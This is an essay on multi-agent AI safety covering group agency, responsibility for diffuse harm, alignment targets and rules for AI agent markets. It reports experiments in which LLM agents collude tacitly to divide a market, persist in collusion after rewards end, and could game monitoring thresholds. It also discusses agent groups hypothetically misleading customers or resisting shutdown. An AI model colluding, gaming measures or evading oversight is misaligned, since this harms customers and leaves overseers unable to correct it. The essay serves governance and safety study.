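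Even careful checking may not expose a gamed measure or a false picture assembled from separate reports, because every figure may be correct. An agent could help by stating what its figure leaves out, but only if it knows that the omission matters. To find the error, someone has to look beyond the reported figures, for example by tracking orders through all ten stages or counting the crimes that victims do not report.

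Once someone has done that and told the agents, the older concept of deception becomes useful again. If the ten firms' agents learned that only 60% of orders arrive as they should, and kept advertising 95% so that customers would continue to order, they would meet all three of Ward's conditions.

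## Whether a group of AI agents can have goals and bear responsibility

Accurate reports from ten agents can together mislead customers even if none of the agents intends to. If the ten agents formed one larger agent, however, that agent might intend to mislead them, and the harm would then be attributable to it. The larger agent could also have goals that conflict with what people want, or a reason to resist shutdown, and the concepts developed for single systems would apply to it directly.

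Philosophers call a collective a group agent if it has beliefs and goals of its own that do not simply repeat those of its members. People often talk about companies and states this way. Anthony Quinton thought such talk was only a metaphor, as List recounts in *Group Responsibility* (2019). On his view, saying that the working class is determined to resist a law just means that most workers are. A problem about voting shows why Quinton's view is too simple.

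### Views that differ from the members' views

Suppose three AI agents decide whether a company should release a product. All three accept that the company should release it if and only if it is safe and there is demand for it.

| | The product is safe | There is demand | Release it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent B | Yes | No | No |
| Agent C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

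Although each agent's answers are consistent, the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. If each agent were equally likely to accept or reject each premise, independently of the others, this would happen in 6 out of 64 cases, or about 9% of the time.

The group can follow the votes on the premises and release the product, although two of its three members oppose releasing it. If it instead follows the vote on the conclusion, it must deny either that the product is safe or that there is demand, although most members accept each claim. A consistent group therefore has to hold at least one view that most of its members reject.

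A group might act on a conclusion that all its members reject. Suppose the agents must also judge whether the release is legal, and each of the three agents doubts a different one of the three premises. Every agent then opposes the release, but a majority of two to one accepts each premise, so a group that bases its decision on those votes releases the product. An engineer who asked each agent separately would predict the wrong decision. List gives a similar example of a court that finds a defendant liable although none of its three judges thinks the defendant is liable.

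Other voting rules do not remove the difficulty. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) proved that no method of combining votes on connected questions can guarantee complete and consistent group views while meeting three conditions. The method must accept any combination of consistent individual views, treat all members equally, and settle every question in the same way, using only the votes on that question. The three agents avoid this result by dropping the last condition and letting their votes on safety and demand settle the question of release.

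The problem can also arise over time. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. When it considers other spending in September, its earlier decisions limit what it can consistently say. A group of AI agents would be in the same position if its later decisions had to be consistent with a shared record of past ones.

These examples are counterexamples to Quinton's account, because the group's view is not a summary of what its members think. But a spreadsheet could apply the same rule to the votes, so having a separate view does not make a group an agent. An agent must also have goals and act on them.

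### Two tests of agency

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List counts something as an agent if it has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the ability to act on both. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a practical test of whether treating a system as an agent lets us predict a great deal about its behaviour. We can predict a chess program's moves very well by assuming that it wants to win, but for a volcano we do better using physics.

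List regards passing this test as evidence of agency, not as what agency consists of. He argues that social scientists could not explain what companies and states do without ascribing goals to them, and that this gives us a provisional reason to think the goals are real. We have no such reason for pedestrians who happen to share a street. Even a strike can be explained by the workers' own aims, without a group agent.

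*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents causally, as systems that would change how they behave if their actions affected the world differently. A company that sets its price to maximise profit meets this definition because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that blocks a pipe does not, since it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

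Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three icy squares. It moves in the direction it chooses 75% of the time and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so choosing right gets the mouse the cheese 70% of the time and choosing left 30%. If someone starts putting the cheese mostly on the left, and the mouse has time to learn this, it will start choosing left.

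The test can also show that the mouse's goal is the cheese and that its position is only a means of getting it. The mouse adapts to changes in the ice only because its position affects its chance of getting the cheese, so it would stop adapting if researchers broke that link. It would still respond to where the cheese was, as long as its choices affected whether it got any.

The tests can give different results. A thermostat meets List's conditions because it registers the temperature, has a target and acts to reach it. It fails the test that Kenton and colleagues propose, because it would keep switching the heater on even if the heater began to cool the room. The thermostat and its design process together pass, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do this. For the same reason, Kenton and colleagues usually count a training process as an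 agent but not the fixed program it produces.

### A company, a market and ten rivals

In a hypothetical company, AI agents buy parts, set prices and write advertisements. They share a record of decisions, and a coordinating agent assigns their work to raise profit. An outsider could predict that the company would look for another supplier if parts became more expensive, without knowing which agent would do so. The company would also change its plans if it learned that advertising no longer increased sales. It passes both tests, so it makes sense to ask whether its goals match its owners' and whether it would hide anything from them. Some of the agent teams that departed from their developer's specification in experiments had a similar structure, though nobody tested them for agency in this way.

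A market is harder to classify. If frost destroys half the orange crop, the price rises and many shoppers buy apples instead. The aims of the buyers and sellers explain this without assuming that the market has a goal of saving oranges. Economists can sometimes predict prices by imagining a planner who maximises the total gains from trade, which might be a reason to attribute that goal to the market. But the prediction fails when there are externalities, which are a common source of diffuse harm.

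We can use the second test to count the agents in the ten-firm example. Suppose each unchecked agent causes every owner a loss of *d* instead of 1. Each owner gains 3 − *d* by dropping the checks, so all ten drop them until *d* reaches 3. A single agent serving all ten owners would compare the gain of 3 with the total damage of 10*d*, and would restore the checks once *d* passed 0.3. When *d* is 1, as in the original example, the checks are off, so the firms behave as ten agents with ten goals.

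The owners don't aim at the damage either. Every owner would still drop the checks if each unchecked agent benefited the other owners instead of harming them, so the harm is a side effect.

A group agent would have served these owners better because it would have kept the checks. Outsiders would have much less reason to welcome one, because when the damage falls on the public, an agent serving all ten owners would run everything unchecked. But the harm would no longer be diffuse, because a regulator could prevent it by stopping that one agent.

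### Goals that no part has

The number of agents in a system can also depend on how finely an analyst divides it. Kenton and colleagues discuss a common design for learning by trial and error, in which an "actor" chooses whichever action a "critic" rates most highly, and the critic tries to predict each action's reward. The actor's goal is high ratings, and the critic's is accurate ones. Together, the two parts choose actions to obtain reward, but an analyst who treated only the critic as an agent would conclude that the system was not trying to influence its surroundings.

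Kenton and colleagues accept both a detailed description with two agents and a coarser description of the same system with one. They say that existing methods for analysing one agent's incentives do not work on the detailed description, and that researchers would need to develop a concept of joint incentives. This matters for teams of AI agents because a team could pursue a goal that appears in no member's instructions, and someone who examined the members one at a time might not find it.

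Andrew Critch declines to call his robust agent-agnostic processes agents, but *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* gives an informal definition for readers who want to do so. Such a process is an agent if the boundary between it and its surroundings cuts across the boundaries of the agents that carry it out, and if it tends to continue when someone interferes with one of them. This definition is very permissive. A rumour has no beliefs or goals, but it arguably meets the definition because it involves only part of each person's life and continues when one person stops repeating it.

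Paul Christiano asked what in the production web was pursuing production. He argued that competition rewards companies for producing but doesn't require any of them to value production for its own sake. If something in the web did value it that way, either an individual AI system was misaligned or a new goal-seeker had formed across many systems. Critch's story doesn't describe such a goal-seeker or explain how it would form.

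The thermostat example suggests a partial answer. If automation began to slow production, customers would move to companies that had kept their human staff, and the web as a whole would change course. Competition and the companies together might therefore pass the second test, as the thermostat does together with its designers. But they would be a very limited agent. Competition rewards whatever is profitable now, so it cannot plan to accept lower output this year for higher output later, or to behave well until an inspector has left. Christiano's objection still applies to any account in which the web itself must scheme.

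In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect some collectives to be more unified than this. They suggest that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any task people routinely do) may first appear as a "patchwork" of less capable agents with complementary skills. For example, one agent might plan a financial report, a second find the company's filings, a third extract the figures and a fourth analyse them. Much as people form corporations, such agents could form group agents whose beliefs and goals are distinct from those of their members.

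AI agents have some advantages over people in doing this. They can exchange information quickly, they may be copies of the same model, and one coordinator could deal with all of them directly instead of through layers of managers. Tomašev and colleagues also describe a looser possibility, in which agents interact like traders in a market and the group develops abilities that no single agent has. They warn that people might not notice when such a group became generally intelligent, and recommend watching for groups that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, and for stable clusters of agents that communicate intensively.

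These signs would show that a group is capable, but not necessarily that it has goals. A market, for example, solves problems that no trader could solve alone. To test whether a cluster is a group agent, researchers could change what its joint actions achieve and see whether its behaviour changes in a way that its members' separate goals do not explain. In the ten-firm example, they could raise the damage slowly and see whether the firms restored their checks at 0.3 or at 3.

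### Fitness to bear responsibility

Having goals is not enough to make something responsible for what it does. A dog has goals, but we do not blame it as we would a person. List sets three conditions for responsibility. The agent must be able to make moral judgements about its choices and act on them, it must have access to the information it needs for those judgements, and it must have control over what it chooses. He argues that a well-organised company can meet all three, since it can set up procedures for judging its own conduct.

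The *Herald of Free Enterprise* disaster shows why group responsibility might matter. The ferry sank in the English Channel in 1987, and almost 200 people died. An inquiry found that the company's safety standards were very poor at every level, but the courts held no individual responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. If the company was itself a responsible agent, it could have borne the remaining responsibility. A court can fine a company or restrict its operations, and List thinks it can do so without granting the company the moral rights of a person, because companies are not conscious.

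List also warns against treating a group as an agent just because we want to hold someone responsible. He imagines a freak stampede in a town centre in which no pedestrian, police officer or official did anything wrong. People are injured, but that does not make the crowd an agent. Like the crowd, the ten firms have no shared procedures or goals. But their owners, unlike the pedestrians, know what they are doing, so we need to look more closely at the individuals.

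List argues that when a single AI system causes harm, responsibility can fall on the people who operate it, the owners and regulators who authorise its use, and the people who design it. Since these people may not bear full responsibility between them, he proposes that regulators permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if it can make and follow moral judgements, or if someone has agreed to take on its liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring moral AI is too onerous when there are other ways to check a system's quality. It also argues that transferring liability fills the remaining gap in responsibility only where there are independent grounds for holding a group responsible.

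A liability rule can still prevent harm without settling who deserves blame. If each owner in the ten-firm example had to compensate the other nine for the damage done by the owner's agent, an owner who dropped the checks would owe 9, the same as under the corrective charge. Owners would therefore keep the checks. The rule works even though no agent has malfunctioned and no group agent exists. But a court would have to establish whose agents ran unchecked and how much damage each one did.

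### Many hands

In a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this difficulty the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible for the result. Tomašev and colleagues expect the same problem in large networks of AI agents.

Thompson argued that individuals are responsible to the extent that what they did, or failed to do, was one cause of the result, and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that person may have known or controlled little, and he rejected blaming everyone in the organisation equally, because their parts differed.

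By this standard, the owners in the ten-firm example cannot plead ignorance, but some might plead compulsion. When the other nine firms run unchecked, keeping the checks costs an owner 2. If the business is otherwise worth 100, that loss is a poor excuse for harming nine other people. If it is worth only 8, keeping the checks would ruin the owner, leaving them with −1.

A developer that sold all ten agents would share responsibility if it foresaw the clutter and could have designed the agents to prevent it. So would a marketplace operator that saw the damage and had the authority to require checks. Both would share responsibility for failing to act, even though every agent worked as intended. Good records would help establish who knew what, but they would not help with harms in which no single contribution seems to matter.

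### Contributions that make no difference

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button. Each press increases the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to feel, but together the presses cause agony. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if its own effects are imperceptible.

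This excuse doesn't work in the original ten-firm example, where each unchecked agent clearly does 9 in damage to the other owners. It becomes tempting as the number of firms and people grows. If a million firms each did 10 in damage, spread evenly over a million people, each firm would harm each person by only a hundred-thousandth of a unit, but every person would lose 10 in total.

In other cases a single contribution makes no difference. Suppose the marketplace fails completely once six firms run unchecked, and all ten do. It would still have failed if any one of them had kept its checks. List points out that a single vote likewise makes no difference when a motion passes by a wide margin, although it seems wrong that nobody who voted for it bears any responsibility. He mentions a criterion from legal theory, the NESS test, under which an act counts as a contribution if it is a necessary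 element of some set of conditions sufficient for the result. Any six of the firms would have been enough to cause the failure, and each firm is a necessary member of some set of six, so all ten contributed.

Shelly Kagan offered a different answer in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011). He argued that if enough acts together cause a harm, one of them must trigger it, so anyone whose act might be the trigger should take that risk into account. Suppose the marketplace's failure would do 100 units of damage and each of the other nine firms has an even chance of running unchecked. The chance that exactly five of them do, so that one more would cause the failure, is 126/512, or about 25%. A firm that runs unchecked therefore does about 25 units of expected damage.

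But if each of the others has a 90% chance of running unchecked, the figure falls to about 0.7, and if they are all certain to, it falls to zero. Kagan's argument is weakest where everyone predictably follows the same incentive, as the agents in the ten-firm example do. Julia Nefsky also objected that some harms may have no sharp threshold for any single act to cross. The NESS test handles the predictable case better because it doesn't depend on what the other firms are likely to do. It identifies contributors, but it doesn't show what any of them should have done when stopping alone would have achieved nothing.

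### A duty to change the rules

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young addressed that question in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011). She describes Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat because a developer has bought the building. Sandy cannot afford a suitable home near her work, and when she finds a flat further away, she does not have the three months' rent required as a deposit. She faces homelessness even though everyone she deals with follows the law and the usual practices. Young calls this structural injustice, meaning that the combined effect of many people's ordinary conduct puts some of them at risk of deprivation or domination.

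Young argued that everyone who contributes to such a process shares a forward-looking responsibility to join with others in changing it, though she did not think they all deserve blame. How much each person should do depends on their power over the process, how much they benefit from it, their interest in changing it, and their ability to act with others. People harmed by the process share the responsibility too, because they have a strong interest in reform and often understand the problem best.

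The table applies these ideas to the ten-firm example, in which every agent behaves as intended. The parties are the developers who supply the agents, the firms that deploy them, and rule-makers such as the marketplace operator or a regulator.

| Approach | Developers | Deployers | Rule-makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson: knowing, uncoerced causes | To blame if they foresaw the damage and could have designed against it | To blame unless they were ignorant or keeping the checks would have ruined them | To blame if they saw the damage and had authority to stop it |
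| Parfit and the NESS test: joint contribution | Contributed if the damage required what they supplied | Contributed, even if stopping alone would have changed nothing | Contributed if the damage required their permission |
| Young: shared duty to reform | Make checks cheaper and help firms verify each other's conduct | Support and join a binding agreement | Change the rules so that careful firms do not lose by them |

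Young's approach fits diffuse harm best because it requires people to do something that could work. An owner would only lose by restoring the checks alone, but could gain by helping to bring about a binding agreement. However, a campaign for a new rule, like the repair of a shared trading halt, can stall because no owner would gain by paying for it alone.

In a foreword to the book, Martha Nussbaum objected that a purely forward-looking duty lets people off too easily. Someone who neglects it for years has done something wrong, and others can reasonably blame them for it. This objection is persuasive, and it also makes the problem of many hands easier to handle. Investigators may never determine how much of the clutter came from one firm's agent, but they can often find out who refused to sign an agreement or lobbied against a charge.

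## What the alignment target would be for many interacting systems

Anyone who asks ten rival owners of AI agents to support a new rule has to say what the rule should achieve. When one agent serves one owner, its alignment target can be what that owner wants. But ten owners want different things, and other people affected by their agents may want something else.

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, call an AI system directly aligned if its goals are consistent with its operator's, and socially aligned if its goals are consistent with society's, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. In one of their examples, Mark runs a social network and builds a system that keeps people using it. The system also sharply increases political polarisation, but Mark leaves it running. It is directly aligned but not socially aligned. The same is true of the agents in the ten-firm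 example. Judging social alignment requires some idea of what society's goals are, and researchers have suggested several.

### Total welfare

One option is to aim for the highest total welfare, counting everyone's equally. This is the utilitarian version of what economists call a "social welfare function", a formula that scores outcomes for a whole society. A Rawlsian function, named after the philosopher John Rawls, considers only the worst-off person. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists a similar idea among four common assumptions in alignment research: a system with many principals should satisfy their combined preferences as far as possible.

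Success would mean reaching the highest possible score. Whoever chooses the formula has great power, because two formulas can rank the same outcomes differently. An analyst could estimate people's gains and losses from what they choose, pay or report, but would need a common scale to add them up. The ten-firm example measures each owner's result in units of whatever that owner values, and one owner's unit may matter less than another's. A total also doesn't show who loses. Korinek and Balwit add that welfare functions are usually based only on consequences, so they can leave out duties that people think matter in themselves.

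### A fair procedure

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that the main task is to find fair principles for AI that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, rather than to find the true moral principles. Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, treat alignment as the fair treatment of people's claims. They object that two popular targets, following human intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless", give too little guidance to systems that deal with multiple parties. In the ten-firm example, an agent would have to drop the checks to help its owner but keep them to avoid harming everyone else, so telling it to be both helpful and harmless would not determine what it should do.

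Under this target, a group of systems succeeds if it follows rules that the people affected chose by a fair process, either directly or through representatives. An evaluator could check who had a say, what they knew, whether they could appeal, and whether the losing side still accepts the process.

Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming a single correct set of values, but objects that it moves the problem from finding the right values to defining a fair process. For example, someone has to decide whether only the ten owners can vote or also the public, who may bear the damage. A fair process can also produce a bad rule if every participant is mistaken.

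### Continued human influence

A third target is that people remain able to change what the systems do, an ability they would lose in gradual disempowerment. Trivedi and colleagues want designers to build human agency into the structure of AI systems.

By this standard, a society succeeds if people who want a change can still bring it about without undue hardship. Nobody has to settle the best result in advance, because people go on deciding. Regulators could measure this influence with drills, for example by requiring the ten firms to restore their checks for a week each year and recording how long the change takes. If it took two days one year and three weeks the next, people would be losing influence even if profits and customer satisfaction were rising.

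But people can have influence and use it badly. The owners in the ten-firm example have full control over their agents, and they choose to drop the checks. Influence may also be very unequal, and an average would not show this.

### Limits on harm

People could try to keep any harm bounded and reversible instead of aiming for the best result. Tomašev and colleagues propose circuit breakers that slow or stop AI agents when a warning sign, such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents, passes a threshold. They also propose limits on capability that would apply if, for instance, one group of agents was taking over the available computing power. The response could range from higher transaction costs for a few agents to a pause in all non-essential activity.

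Success would mean that no loss exceeds a set limit and that people can undo the damage within a set time. Whoever chooses the limit and the recovery time decides how much harm is acceptable. This target is probably the easiest to measure, since a regulator can compare losses with the limit and rehearse a recovery.

Limits can fail when many small contributions add up. Großmann imagines hackers who would normally give up on an unfamiliar computer system. An AI model explains how the system is built, interprets its logs and helps adapt existing code. Each answer is acceptable on its own, but together they make the attack possible. Reversibility is also hard to judge outside a laboratory. Großmann cites a method by Krakovna and colleagues that can reduce side effects in controlled settings by encouraging an agent to preserve its ability to do future tasks. The method is much harder to apply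 to a society.

### Institutions that carry shared values

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) want to align AI systems, and at the same time the institutions around them, with what people value. The "stack" is the series of levels between a person and the wider economy. Someone might join a social network for meaningful connection, but each level keeps less of what they wanted: the recommendation system records it as engagement, the company as daily active users, and the market as quarterly revenue.

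Edelman and colleagues partly blame the way designers represent values. A ranking of preferences shows that someone put work before family, but not whether they did so out of ambition or because of social pressure. Written principles can express more, but they leave open what a value is and how values relate to each other. Edelman and colleagues therefore propose "thick models of value", which would record the reasons behind values and help distinguish values from passing wants or addictions. An assistant with such a model might learn that a user who asks about health wants vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life.

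Success would mean that institutions act on what people care about without distorting it. Communities would choose their own values, but whoever designs the model would decide what can count as a value. Researchers could measure distortion by asking users what they want from a service and comparing their answers with what the company rewards. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical and has few implementations. The approach would also help less when people understand each other's values but cannot all get what they want.

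### Where the targets disagree

In the original ten-firm example, keeping all the checks gives the highest total, and every owner would agree to it. Now suppose one firm gains 15 from running its agent unchecked, while the other nine still gain 3 each. Every owner still loses 1 for each unchecked agent.

| Firms running unchecked | Combined result for the ten owners |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Only the firm that gains 15 | 15 − 10 = 5 |
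| That firm and one other | 18 − 20 = −2 |
| All ten | 42 − 100 = −58 |

Total welfare is now highest when the high-gain firm alone runs unchecked. Its owner gets 14 and the other nine get −1 each. A rule of unanimous consent without compensation forbids this, because nine owners would object. This outcome is also worse under a Rawlsian welfare function, since the worst-off owner would fall from 0 to −1.

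Compensation can remove the disagreement. If the high-gain owner pays each of the others 1.20, they each end at 0.20 and the high-gain owner keeps 3.20, so all ten would agree. Under a corrective charge of 9, the high-gain owner would also choose to run unchecked, but the others would still lose unless the regulator passed the money on to them.

The total also depends on the common scale. If each of the high-gain owner's units mattered 0.6 times as much as anyone else's, the gain of 14 would count as 8.4, which is less than the others' loss of 9, so keeping all the checks would be better.

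The remaining targets depend on facts that the numbers don't include. Under a target of continued human influence, dismissing the only people able to do the checks would count against the firm. A limit of 2 units of damage per owner would let any two firms run unchecked, even two ordinary ones, leaving the owners with a combined −14. For shared values, the source of the 15 matters, because faster delivery of medicines could produce the same figure as advertising that tricks people into buying things they regret.

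### Voting cycles and Arrow's theorem

Owners who disagree about a target might vote on it. Suppose three owners rank three possible rules as follows, and Owner C believes spot checks cost money but catch nothing.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner A | Full checks | Spot checks | No checks |
| Owner B | Spot checks | No checks | Full checks |
| Owner C | No checks | Full checks | Spot checks |

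Two of the three owners prefer full checks to spot checks, two prefer spot checks to no checks, and two prefer no checks to full checks. Whichever rule they adopt, a majority would prefer another. If they vote on two rules first and then put the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of voting chooses the result.

The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that a cleverer way of combining rankings cannot solve the problem in general. If there are at least three options, no method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a complete and consistent collective ranking while meeting three conditions:

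1. If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
2. The collective ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.
3. No single person's preferences always prevail.

Adding up welfare avoids Arrow's result by using how much each person gains or loses, not just the order of their preferences. But it requires a common scale for comparing people's gains and losses, which makes total welfare hard to measure.

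Korinek and Balwit suggest settling for an incomplete ranking. People may agree on which option is worst without agreeing on how to rank the rest. An AI system would then be socially aligned if it never made a choice that contradicted what people agreed on. The three owners agree on nothing so far, but if they all ranked "no checks and no records" below the other three rules, the target would exclude it.

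Since complete agreement is rare, Korinek and Balwit would also accept nearly universal agreement. The share of voters who must agree rises with the number of options. In a cycle of *n* options, each voter can agree with at most *n* − 1 of the *n* comparisons, so a cycle is impossible if each comparison needs the support of more than (*n* − 1)/*n* of the voters. This threshold is two thirds for three options and 90% for ten. Larger groups tend to agree on less, so a target for the whole world would cover only a few matters, such as avoiding human extinction.

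Another approach, pluralistic alignment, lets different groups set their own targets. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) observes that this replaces one contested target with many. Pluralistic alignment could help a single assistant serve people with different values, but it would not help the ten firms, whose agents already have ten targets.

### Measures and values that change

Any target needs a measure, and agents can game measures. Tomašev and colleagues expect capable agents to stay just below fixed thresholds, for example by slowing their transactions to avoid triggering a circuit breaker. They recommend changing the measures over time and hiding the exact triggers, as financial auditors do.

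AI can also change what people want. Großmann calls this "performative target shift" and suggests, for instance, that people who often interact with AI systems may gradually accept those systems having more autonomy. As with the owners who came to mind the damage less, we cannot tell from the shift alone whether people have learned something or been manipulated.

Evaluators could try to avoid this problem by judging AI systems only by the values people held before using them, but that would rule out moral progress. Edelman and colleagues point out that a ranking of preferences would record the rejection of slavery as just another change in taste. They want models that distinguish changes people would endorse on reflection from changes due to pressure or manipulation. This distinction is right but hard to apply when people use AI to help them reflect. Researchers could at least compare the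 views of people who use a system with those of similar people who do not. A difference would show that the system had influenced its users, though not whether the influence was legitimate.

### Pursuing a target through rules

Developers could train every agent to pursue a collective target, but an agent might then have to act against its owner. People could instead change the rules under which agents interact, so that each agent serves both the target and its owner. *Institutional AI* therefore examines which environments make following the rules an agent's best choice.

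In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues combine rules with requirements for individual agents in four layers:

1. **Market design.** Agents trade in a controlled environment with limited access to the outside world. Each has an identity linked to a legal owner, and a tamper-proof record stores its actions. Agents pay for harm they cause to others. For example, an agent that fills a shared database with text that is 95% redundant would pay a high fee, because the clutter makes searches slower and less accurate for everyone.
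2. **Baseline agent safety.** Each agent must be aligned, resist attacks and stop on command before it can enter the market.
3. **Monitoring and oversight.** People and automated systems watch for dangerous patterns, test the market by attacking it, and investigate failures.
4. **Regulatory mechanisms.** Governments, insurers and other outside bodies assign liability, set standards, limit concentrations of power and coordinate between countries.

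The plan assumes its four layers mostly fail for different reasons. If each layer independently missed 10% of dangerous events, one in 10,000 would get past all four. But if all four relied on the same faulty records, they could all miss the same 10%. Safety checks may also make careful agents slower and more expensive than careless ones. Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that would let careful agents charge more, though they acknowledge that the risks are often hard to estimate in advance.

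### Experiments with governed markets

A companion paper, also called *Institutional AI*, tests published rules in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two firms can make the same two products, and each firm makes a different one more cheaply. They can collude without talking if each makes only its cheaper product and leaves the other to its rival.

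The experiment builds on a study by Lin and colleagues in which a product's price was 100 minus half its total output, and a unit cost one firm 40 and the other 50. If the firms compete, the equilibrium price is about 63 and each firm earns about 1,444 per round. If they divide the market and each produces the most profitable amount, the price is 70 and each earns 1,800. Colluding is therefore worth about 356 a round to each firm. According to *Institutional AI*, sanctions deter collusion if

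*pS* ≥ *Δπ*,

where *p* is the chance that collusion leads to a sanction, *S* is the expected loss from the sanction, and *Δπ* is the extra profit from colluding. With Lin and colleagues' figures, a fine of 35% of the round's profit would be 630, which is enough if the chance of a fine is at least 56%. A fine of the whole profit would be enough at about 20%.

The researchers compared three sets of conditions. The first had no rules against collusion. In the second, the agents' instructions included a written ban. In the third, one program looked for signs that the firms were dividing the market, and another applied published sanctions: a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profit, and finally suspension. Firms could return to good standing by changing their behaviour.

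The agents used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash, in three matching pairs and three mixed ones. The researchers ran each set of conditions 90 times. They scored collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe), based on how much the firms specialised and how far one firm dominated each product, compared with the competitive equilibrium.

| | No rules | Written ban | Published sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
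| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

Sanctions lowered the average score for all six pairs. The written ban had little effect overall, and the score for two GPT-5 Mini agents was higher with the ban (3.60) than without it (2.93). But the threat of sanctions was often not enough by itself. The program had to act in 81 of the 90 runs, and it issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions.

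The results are good evidence that enforced rules can change what these agents do, but weaker evidence that customers benefit. The program punished firms for much the same signs the researchers used to score collusion, so firms could improve their scores by learning to avoid those signs. One condition for returning to good standing was a concentration index of no more than 0.65, which two firms can meet by splitting a product's sales 77 to 23. Average total profit fell from 79,829 without rules to 66,815 with sanctions, but some of that drop came from the fines. Agents facing sanctions also received a status notice every round, and the main comparison does not separate the effects of the notices and the fines. The study also involved only two firms, so the harm was not diffuse.

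*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) studied a larger market of 18 agents using DeepSeek-V3. Each agent could produce one of three goods and needed the other two. An agent could cheat by taking a partner's goods without delivering its own. Ng and Shen compared eight sets of conditions over 200 rounds while adding disruptive agents. One set used sanctions adapted from *Institutional AI*, and others used reputation scores or binding contracts.

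Mediation worked best. Agents could hand a trade to a neutral program, which carried it out under rules they had voted for at the start. Ng and Shen then tried six versions of an attack on the market. The most effective one reduced the honest agents' results by 13.3% without stopping trade. But a mediator would not protect outsiders, and neither would a contract between the ten owners.

Rules alone may also not be enough. Ng and Shen cite a proof by Huang and colleagues that if contracts are incomplete, no mechanism can fully close the gap between what self-interested agents do and the best collective result. Agents that also care about the group can close it, so how agents are trained still matters.

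Changing the incentives may not stop agents that have already learned to collude. In *Sticky Collusion* (2026), agents kept colluding at nearly the same rate after the researchers stopped rewarding them for it. Penalizing collusion while the reward continued did not reliably stop them either. Once the reward had ended, wiping both agents' memories stopped the collusion in every case. In the Cournot experiment, the first sanction took effect around the fifth round on average, possibly before such a habit could form. Regulators might therefore need the power to reset agents as well as to fine their owners.

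### Who sets and enforces the rules

Researchers wrote most of the rules in these experiments, but in a real market the firms would try to influence them. In the altered ten-firm example, a ban on running unchecked would cost the high-gain owner 14, while having no ban would cost each other firm only 1. That owner therefore has much more reason to lobby than any other. If the regulator allowed only firms with large gains to run unchecked, ordinary firms would have a reason to exaggerate their gains. A corrective charge avoids this problem because it does not depend on a firm's gain.

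Tomašev and colleagues recommend several independent bodies with the power to investigate and intervene. Licensed private auditors and insurers could also compete to certify that agents meet public standards. But some infrastructure, such as the register of agents' identities, would probably have to be central. A company or a group of AI agents that gained control of it could disable the safeguards or turn them against rivals. Dividing authority reduces this danger but makes it harder to act quickly.

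Openness helps outsiders detect abuse. *Institutional AI* proposes publishing the rules in full and recording every sanction in a permanent log, so anyone with access to the log could check whether a fine followed from the rules. Publishing everything conflicts with the advice to hide the triggers so that agents cannot game them. Regulators could compromise by publishing the rules and penalties but keeping secret which firms they will inspect and when, as tax authorities do.

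The rules also need public acceptance. Trivedi and colleagues argue that people resist, evade or abandon arrangements they no longer consider legitimate. Even a well-designed charge could fail if the people who bear the damage had no say in it.

### Alignment at every level

Großmann argues that each level of organisation needs its own guarantee. This leads to the further claim that nobody can certify alignment permanently. People have to keep checking, because society changes in response to AI.

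As part of this argument, Großmann cites proofs that checking whether an AI system meets a given standard for every possible input is, in the worst case, too hard to be practical, and for some kinds of system impossible. A limited number of tests generally cannot guarantee good behaviour across an unlimited range of situations. Großmann acknowledges that these results do not rule out guarantees for narrow tasks.

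The other part concerns the surroundings. Many institutions rely on the time and effort it takes to use them. Few people would write hundreds of comments on a proposed regulation. AI agents can do so with little effort, so they could overwhelm a public consultation even if every comment were lawful and every agent did what its user wanted. Korinek and Balwit make a similar point about surveillance. When watching people required a lot of labour, governments reserved it for important suspects, and there was little need for a law against watching everyone. AI reduces the labour required, which creates a need for such a law even if no one's values have changed.

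Großmann argues convincingly against permanent certification, but a certificate can be useful without being permanent. Inspectors certify aircraft, for example, and then inspect them again. A certificate for a group of AI agents could state its target, the conditions it covers and the date it expires. Suppose inspectors certified that the ten firms' rules gave the highest total welfare when every firm gained 3. They would have to check the rules again once one firm's gain rose to 15.

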